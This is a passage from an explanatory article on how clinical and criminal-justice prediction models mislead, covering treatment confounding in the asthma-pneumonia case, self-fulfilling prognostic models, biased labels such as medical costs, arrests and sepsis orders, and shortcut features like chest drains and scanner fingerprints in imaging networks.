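| Set the asthma term to zero by hand | About 9.6% | Removes the apparent protection but not the missing danger |
| Make the asthma term positive by hand | Whatever the expert chooses | The correct value has to come from outside the model |

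Editing a readable model is the easiest of these, but it depends on someone noticing that a term looks wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. If doctors had sent only 40% of the asthmatics in the example to intensive care, the fitted effect would have been +4 points instead of the true +10. An expert reading the graph would probably have accepted that effect because it has the right sign.

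### Risk under past care and risk under a stated treatment

The 5.75% figure correctly describes how often asthmatics with pneumonia die when doctors treat them as they did in the past. A hospital could use it to forecast next year's deaths if it kept admitting patients the same way. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely that patient is to die if sent home, which the figure does not measure.

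*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) defines the two quantities formally. In simplified notation, the risk under past care is P(Y = 1 | X), the share of patients with features X who had the outcome, whatever treatment they received. The *risk under a stated treatment* a is P(Yᵃ = 1 | X), where Yᵃ is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a. For asthmatics in the example, the risk is 5.75% under past care, 20% without intensive care and 5% with it. The admission decision depends on the risks with and without intensive care, but a standard model gives only the risk under past care, which is an average of those two weighted by how often doctors used each option. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) extends the definition to plans that unfold over time, such as starting a drug now and staying on it.

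The same problem affects QRISK3, a model that British doctors use to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. It estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers studied people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored that some began taking them later. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a person may therefore seem to be at low risk because similar people went on to take statins. Someone who reads the result as the risk without treatment may decide against a drug that would help.

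A model can give absurd advice even when treatment is among its inputs, as an example from van Geloven and colleagues shows. The inputs to the PREDICT model, built on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders, include whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. For one woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model estimates an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. This is probably because the model lacks her history of high blood pressure, which would have led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised her risk.

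Building the model from only untreated patients would give about the same 8%, since people who go without a drug differ from those who take it. Researchers also make the reverse mistake of using only treated patients. A review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, found that all 58 included only people who received it. The stated main aim of eleven of them was nevertheless to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

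Adding more variables can make a model more misleading. A model of covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom seemed to show that current smokers were at lower risk than non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it would have attributed some of the harm from smoking to the disease. According to van Geloven and colleagues, the misreading almost led France to leave smokers out of its policies for protecting vulnerable people.

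In the pneumonia example, a hospital that acted on the model's mistake could at least discover it. If the hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, about 400 of the 2,000 asthmatics would die, rather than 115, a death rate of 20% instead of the predicted 5.75%. Other models can do harm without a similar drop in measured performance.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients it expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours are more deadly, so patients who have them lose the treatment. But these patients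 also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the people who would benefit most. More of them die early, as the model predicted, and the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before.

These invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours do. The table compares this example with a useful model that identifies people at high risk of a heart attack. Without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack. Giving the drug to the high-risk group halves the number of heart attacks in that group.

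| Change in treatment | Deaths or heart attacks, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 90 → 110 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| Give a preventive drug to high-risk people | 50 → 30 | 0.70 → 0.60 |

After deployment, the harmful model's AUROC rises and the useful model's falls, so a hospital that chose between them by that measure would keep the harmful one.

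Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients differ in one feature with two possible values, and doctors treat a patient only if the predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes get worse. The proof assumes that:

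- doctors previously treated everyone or treated nobody;
- under the new policy, they treat one group but not the other;
- the mix of patients does not change;
- neither group has a certain outcome, before or after the change.

Suppose the outcome is survival and treatment improves it in both groups. The model must then be self-fulfilling. If doctors used to treat everyone, it is also harmful, because one group loses a treatment that worked. If they used to treat nobody, the model helps, with the same rise in AUROC, because the group with the better prognosis now does even better. These results do not depend on how well the model ranked patients beforehand, so a high AUROC in an earlier validation study does not rule out harm.

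The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after the change, so a calibration check would find a discrepancy. However, it would also find one in the heart-attack model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment has not changed or the change makes no difference to the outcome. A model that passes both checks has therefore not improved anyone's treatment. Updating the cancer model on the new data would restore its calibration by lowering the prediction to 20%, but it would also make radiotherapy look even more pointless for the patients who need it.

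The evidence for these results is mathematical, supported by simulations in which a harmful model's AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues did not measure harm in a real hospital, and their theorem does not apply to the pneumonia project, where doctors were already treating asthmatics differently from other patients. But doctors do follow the kind of policy they worry about, using prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook.

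*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical case in which a hospital denies ECMO to everyone with a predicted survival below 10%, which excludes some stem-cell transplant recipients. Their survival may then get worse, and if ECMO improves enough to help them, the hospital will not find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that learning suffers even when the prediction does not change the outcome. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the death does not show whether the prediction was right, even if the patient would have died anyway.

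*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This requires a record of which decisions the predictions influenced, and it leaves less data about the patients whom doctors most often decline to treat.

### What trials and treatment records can repair

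The most reliable way to learn how asthmatics with pneumonia fare at home would be to randomly assign patients to home or hospital. The two groups would then be alike on average, even in ways nobody had recorded. Cooper and colleagues considered this in 1997 and rejected it as unethical, because it would send home some severely ill patients whom their doctors would have admitted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomises doctors, so that some can consult the model and others cannot, as the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Such a trial would show whether access to the model improves patients' outcomes on average, but not what would happen to each type of patient under each treatment. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources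 without harming patients' well-being. That result is encouraging, but the average could hide harm to a small group such as asthmatics.

Hospitals that instead rely on routine records need to know more than whether a model was installed. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates four things: whether the doctor considered the model's recommendation, what the doctor decided, what treatment the patient received, and what happened afterwards. If the treatment matches the recommendation, the doctor may have followed the model or chosen the same treatment without it. If they differ, the doctor may have overruled the model, or the patient may have refused the treatment.

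Trials can also supply the missing treatment effect. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) identifies two broad approaches. One adds effects estimated in trials to a model built on ordinary records, and the other estimates everything from the records. The first approach can go wrong when patients return for another visit. By then a drug may already have lowered a patient's blood pressure, which is an input to the model, so subtracting the drug's full benefit counts part of it twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) avoids this by holding such inputs at the level they would have had without the drug. In data on 4 million people in the United Kingdom, this removed inconsistencies between visits, and the model still ranked patients equally well.

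Estimating the effect from records alone requires stronger assumptions. The follow-up pneumonia study, for example, included 2,287 patients, some treated at home and others in hospital. Of the 686 set aside for testing, doctors had treated 280 at home, while the best network would have sent 394 home. At least 114 of those 394 had been treated in hospital, so nobody saw how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues assumed that their outcomes would have been the same, and estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. They argued that the network took many other characteristics into account and that the assumption was more believable for patients with a predicted risk near 1%, although the asthma rule had also concerned patients who looked low-risk.

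Van Geloven and colleagues' 2020 paper lists three conditions for estimating the risk without treatment from patient records. *Consistency* means the treatment is well defined and each patient's recorded outcome is the outcome under the treatment they actually received. *Positivity* means every type of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. *Exchangeability* means that, among patients with the same recorded features, those who were treated would have had the same risk without treatment as those who were not treated.

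Suppose the hospitals in the invented example had recorded who received intensive care. An analyst could then compare the 1,900 asthmatics who received it with the 100 who did not. This would give the correct risks of death, 5% with intensive care and 20% without, only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If the 100 had been less ill and only 12 of them had died, the analyst would estimate the risk without intensive care at 12%, when for asthmatics as a whole it would still be 20%. Recording how ill each patient was could correct this error, if the records captured what the doctors had responded to when deciding who received intensive care.

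If every asthmatic had gone to intensive care, recording intensive care would not have helped. The two would always occur together, so the data would show only their combined effect of 10 − 15 = −5 points. Asthma adding 10 points and intensive care subtracting 15 would fit the records as well as asthma subtracting 5 and intensive care doing nothing. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) makes the general point that if one type of patient always gets the same treatment, a model has no data on how those patients fare under another.

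Even with 5% of asthmatics untreated, the records alone give only a wide range for the risk that asthmatics would face if none of them received intensive care. The untreated patients contribute 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point to that risk. The other 95% might all have survived without intensive care, or all have died, so the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 96%. Assuming that intensive care never makes a patient more likely to die raises the lower limit to 0.95 × 5 + 1 = 5.75%. The standard model's prediction is therefore the lowest risk possible under that assumption.

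Analysts can narrow the range by judging how strong a hidden confounder could plausibly be. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the omitted-variable formula to flexible machine-learning models and splits the bias into two factors. Analysts can estimate the first from the data, and it is smaller when the recorded variables explain more of the outcome. The second depends on how strongly the missing variable is related to the treatment and the outcome, which analysts cannot estimate from the data, however many patients they include.

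## What if the data record people's decisions and not the condition itself?

The pneumonia records lacked a treatment that some patients had received. Recorded entries can mislead too, because much of a medical database describes what people did, such as ordering a test, filling a prescription or paying a bill. These actions depend on how ill the patient was, but also on whether the patient sought care, whether anyone provided it and what the doctor suspected. If developers use such an entry as their label, a model can predict it perfectly and still be wrong about the patient's condition.

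Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model to predict next year's medical costs. Patients in one group see a doctor whenever they need to, and cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness. Patients in another group have more trouble getting care, and cost $1,500 per illness. A model that predicted costs perfectly would give the same score, $6,000, to a patient in the first group with three illnesses and a patient in the second with four. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone who scores at least $6,000, patients with three illnesses will get it in the first group but not in the second. More data or a better algorithm would not change this, because the predictions are already perfect.

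### Medical costs as a label for medical need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial product. American health systems use such products to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex health problems extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but these researchers had its inputs, scores and training label, as well as data on the patients' later health.

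The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

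Black and white patients with the same algorithm score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively for the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Across scores, they also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier research suggests that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

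The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers looked to other obstacles to explain the gap, such as transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

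To measure how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients on the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for a new algorithm, because the swaps used patients' actual health, which an algorithm would have to predict.

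The researchers got a more realistic idea from a second experiment, in which they trained three models in the same way, without race, but on different labels. "Avoidable" costs were those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, in data not used for training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
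|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients almost doubles from the first model to the last, even though the models have fairly similar predictive performance and any of their labels is defensible.

Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

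The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the training label, to one that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company defended the algorithm. It was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market when Obermeyer (2024) described the case to the Senate Finance Committee, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*.

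### Doctors' suspicions in hospital records

People's decisions can also enter a model through its inputs, as the missing blood tests in the pneumonia data suggested. Hospital alerts for sepsis are the best-studied example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

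Among the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Imagine a doctor who sees a feverish, confused patient, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The orders enter the record at once, before any result comes back. The causal chain runs

sepsis → doctor's suspicion → order → model's score.

The doctor's order predicts sepsis because the doctor is good at recognising it, so a model that relies on the order repeats the doctor's diagnosis. As with the chest drain, a rule that checked only for the order could have a high AUROC, but it would do no better than chance before the doctor placed any orders.

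In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this by discarding the Epic model's later predictions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and blood lactate tests (which help show how severe sepsis is) as signs that doctors had recognised the illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

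| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before the first order for lactate or a blood culture | 0.49 |
| Before any of these orders | 0.47 |

The 0.87 includes predictions made after patients already met the formal criteria for sepsis, so it is weak evidence of early warning. Researchers usually report the second figure. In an earlier validation at the same hospital, published in 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues found similar performance before onset. They also found that scores often did not cross the alert threshold until after doctors had measured lactate or given antibiotics. In the strictest test, which used only predictions made before any order, the model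 did about as well as picking patients at random. It flagged one in five sepsis cases, and 5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

The decline may reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier as well as the model's reliance on orders. The typical sepsis patient's record contained 79 laboratory and medication orders by the time the patient met the formal criteria, but only 22 when the first sign of treatment appeared. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore be due to timing. The study is stronger evidence that the Epic model could not warn doctors in time than it is for either explanation.

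The study also covered a single hospital. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, where the first version had dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, the second dropped only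 from 0.82 to 0.80. The two studies defined sepsis differently, but the new version also outperformed the old one at every site when Wong and colleagues compared them on the same patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The study also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

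Counting only predictions made before the first order keeps doctors' suspicions out of the inputs, but the label still depends on them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, meaning that doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would count as healthy, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. A false alarm could also count as correct, because the alerts were live during the study and might have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then confirmed it. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk, but found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after hospitals switched versions, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

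### Arrests as a label for crime

US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release people awaiting trial. Developers usually train these scores on rearrests, not on reoffending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines how often violent crimes lead to an arrest. It uses about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, each of whom was either Black or white.

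Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery (36% and 19%) and small for murder (73% and 67%) and rape (27% and 25%). The pattern is reversed for drug and traffic offences, where ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A single correction for race would therefore not suit all crimes.

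Much of the gap came from where people lived. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city the rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. Suppose a person in each city has a 40% chance of committing one such assault. The chance that the person commits the assault and is arrested for it is about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would therefore rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

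The label could be inaccurate even if arrest rates were equal between groups. Police arrest somebody in only about a quarter of recorded rapes, whatever the offender's race, so Fogliato and colleagues warn that a model trained on arrests would severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders. The true arrest rate is probably even lower, since these figures leave out unreported crimes.

With a label like this, adding an informative input can make a model worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* explains how, using the neighbourhood a person lives in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police catch 40% of offences in one neighbourhood and 20% in another. Two people, one from each, have four past arrests. That implies about ten past offences for the first person and twenty for the second. If each of them goes on to commit two offences, plus 0.3 for every past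 one, the results are:

| | Past arrests | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 4 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Lightly policed area | 4 | 20 | 8 | 1.6 |

A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who will commit fewer crimes. A model given only the past arrests will rate the two equally, which is closer to the truth about crime. The paper proves more generally that, for models that are linear in the extra input, developers should leave that input out if its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs when the other inputs are held fixed.

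Nobody can compute the second correlation without knowing the target. When the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 real felony arrests, they had to simulate who reoffended, and whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped depended on what they assumed about its effect on crime. They had better evidence for medical costs, because the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released (a synthetic version, to protect privacy) include later health. A model still trained to predict costs, but without past costs or demographics as inputs, found more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases than a model with all 150 inputs did. It also selected more Black patients.

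Much of the research on fairness in risk scores overlooks the label, the recorded outcome against which predictions are checked. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that journalists at ProPublica accused in 2016 of bias against Black defendants. Many of the technical papers that followed tried to equalise its error rates between races, but used rearrest as the label. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes the problem to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

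### When a label is good enough

One can reply that every label is a proxy, and that refusing to use imperfect ones would mean having no models. The people who chose the labels above had reasons. Care programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted costs. Researchers who validate criminal risk scores often count only arrests for violent crimes, because police have less discretion over those and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims report.

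The defence holds for labels whose errors are unrelated to the model's inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* proves that with such a label, using more inputs still improves predictions of the target. Whether a label is good enough also depends on its use. An insurer needs predicted costs to set a budget, but they are a poor guide to who is ill.

Developers can test a label by comparing it with a measurement that does not share its errors. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by checking whether patients with equal scores were equally healthy. Some of their health measures were more independent than others. The count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, against 4.9), so the count may understate how ill they were. Blood pressure and blood tests depend less on a doctor's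 judgement, though the results exist only for patients who were tested.

If measuring the target for everyone would cost too much, developers can measure it for a subset and use that to compare labels or inputs, even if the subset is too small to train on. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares costs and chronic conditions as labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased label. The method can only choose among labels that somebody has already recorded.

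Another option is to ask experts to judge individual cases. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before sepsis began under the standard definition. A model that flagged sepsis at that moment, or even a few hours earlier, could therefore still be too late. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians may act sooner on a written case than they would on a busy ward.

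For crime, the independent measurement must come from outside the police. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered and drugs they have taken. People may misreport, but their answers do not depend on whom the police chose to arrest. The paper uses the surveys to estimate what share of each type of crime leads to an arrest in each group, then divides recorded arrests by that share to estimate actual offending. The surveys contradict the assumption that an arrest record represents the same amount of crime in every group. The paper's comparison of people with similar arrest records in Harris County, Texas, relied on that assumption when it made the risk scores seem only modestly biased.

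## Which proxies have medical imaging models been found to use?

Besides the patient's condition, a medical image can show what treatment the patient has had, which machine took the image, what marks staff added, and signs of the patient's age and sex. A network can use any of these as a proxy if it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. Researchers have reported examples of each, though some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest.

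### Chest drains

Once the radiologist had noticed that the pneumothorax network was missing cases without drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled the test images for drains and scored the two kinds of case separately. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if the X-ray showed a drain and 60% of the time if it didn't. The AUROC differed as well, and two later studies of other networks found gaps in the same direction:

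| Network | All cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 network | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 2022 network | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| MedCLIP (2026) | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.812 |

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports better performance on X-rays with drains in two public collections. In the most recent study, Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They left its image encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to recognise pneumothorax.

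MedCLIP's gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 of 2019, but this does not mean that it ignores drains. An AUROC compares patients who have the disease with patients who don't, so the size of the gap depends on which patients without the disease go into each comparison. Take the rule from the invented hospital archive that checks only for a drain. In that archive, 80 of 100 patients with pneumothorax had a drain, and so did 45 of the 900 without. The rule's AUROC would be:

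| Patients without pneumothorax in the comparison | Pneumothorax with a drain | Pneumothorax without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.975 | 0.475 |
| Only those who match on drains | 0.5 | 0.5 |

There is no gap in the second row, even though the rule uses only drains. Pedersen and colleagues sorted the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain too, so their test seems closer to the second row. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not state which patients they used for each figure, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

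MedCLIP's predictions were also overconfident, slightly less so for patients with drains. Earlier experiments had found overconfidence in networks that rely on shortcuts, but Pedersen and colleagues saw poor calibration in every task they tried, including the detection of enlarged hearts, so it is weak evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains in particular.

Nobody knows exactly which X-rays contain drains, either. People annotated drains only in X-rays with pneumothorax. For the rest, Pedersen and colleagues used labels from *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), which describes how a second network learned from the human annotations and then labelled the other images. It marked 46% of the test X-rays without pneumothorax as having a drain. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images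 are too few to estimate an error rate, but if a network relies on drains, such errors lower its score in the "no drain" group, because some patients there do have drains, which the network treats as a sign of disease.

Kina and Petersen had the same problem with a different dataset. Their drain detector had an AUROC of only 0.84 on a test of 60 images, so they kept the X-rays with the highest and lowest scores and discarded the uncertain ones.

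*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020), however, reports a system that detects pneumothorax comparably well with and without chest tubes. The system first locates the lungs, then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It also learned to recognise the tubes as a separate task. The researchers used it to find real cases that doctors had missed. Directing the network to the edge of the lung may have made it rely less on the tubes, although comparing subgroups can't confirm that.

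### Hospitals and machines

A network may also recognise where an X-ray comes from. In an invented example, a training set contains 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 300 from the first and 20 from the second show pneumonia. A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUROC of 0.76 on the pooled images, but would do no better than chance within either hospital.

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two institutions and found that the networks did not work well at a third. Zech's group also tried resampling the training data to make pneumonia equally common at each institution, so that recognising the hospital would no longer help a network predict pneumonia.

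Marcus Badgeley and colleagues reported in 2019 that deep learning could predict hip fractures using confounding facts about patients and their care. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on tools for detecting shortcuts, lists scanner identity among the documented proxies for hip fracture.

DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays could rely on confounding factors instead of the disease, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that chest X-ray models from the pandemic used proxies such as the font of a hospital's text on the image, and whether the patient was X-rayed lying down with a portable machine. The second proxy is an effect of the illness, like the chest drain. Staff bring a portable machine to people who are too ill to stand,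 so its use predicts severe disease, but it can't help a model diagnose a patient who walks into a clinic.

These comparisons don't show how much of the problem comes from the machines and how much from differences between the patients. Work on photoacoustic imaging separates the two more clearly. Photoacoustic machines send laser pulses into the body and detect the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images. Sensors had broken or responded slightly too early, the lasers differed in energy, and one machine added faint rings of noise.

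Bender and colleagues then used calf images of 295 people from two of the machines. About half had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. After the researchers corrected the images for the known faults, a network could still tell which machine had taken them, with an AUROC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 when given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

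To test whether a network would use the machine as a proxy, the researchers selected training images so that machine and disease had a correlation of 0.5. If each machine supplied half the images and half the people were ill, 75% of the people scanned on one machine would have the disease, compared with 25% on the other. The trained network did well on test images with the same correlation or a stronger one, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. It tended to classify people scanned on one machine as ill and people scanned on the other as healthy. The share of healthy people it classified correctly differed between the machines by 50 percentage points, and the share of ill people it classified correctly differed by 31. For a network trained on balanced data, neither share differed significantly between the machines.

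Some bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, which could easily arise in a study that recruits patients at one hospital and healthy volunteers at another. Using one machine for everybody would not fully solve the problem, because wear on the sensors could become the proxy if researchers scan the patients one year and the volunteers the next. A weakness of the experiment is that it compared different versions of the same machine model, and machines of an identical version might be harder to tell apart.

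Networks do not use every proxy so readily. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, started from breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients with cancer. The task was to decide whether a single slice of a scan contained a tumour. They built training sets in which some unrelated property always matched the answer, for instance by taking every slice with a tumour from scanners with one magnetic field strength and every slice without from scanners with another. The validation images had the same correlation, but the test images did not. These are the accuracies for a common convolutional network:

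| Property tied to the answer | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (smallest training set) | 71% | 77% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% |

The network relied almost exclusively on the difference between the two field strengths, which people can't see. Repeating the experiment ten times with different patients gave the same result. Ethnicity also matched the label perfectly but did much less damage, presumably because it is harder to detect in a slice of breast tissue. This fits the earlier distinction between how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can pick it up.

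Models that learn from both images and text also retain information about where an image came from. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on such models' internal representations could identify which part of a public X-ray collection an image belonged to. The parts were labelled by folder name, and the folders may not correspond to hospitals. A model also doesn't necessarily use the information it retains. After Bender and colleagues' network was trained on balanced data, its early layers still carried a good deal of information about the machine, although its diagnoses no longer depended noticeably on the machine.

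### Marks on the image

Staff often add something to an image that is not part of the patient, such as the ink around suspicious skin lesions that D'Amour and colleagues discussed. A network that relied on the ink would lack that sign in a photograph taken at home, where nobody has drawn around the mole. It could also raise a false alarm about a harmless mole with ink nearby.

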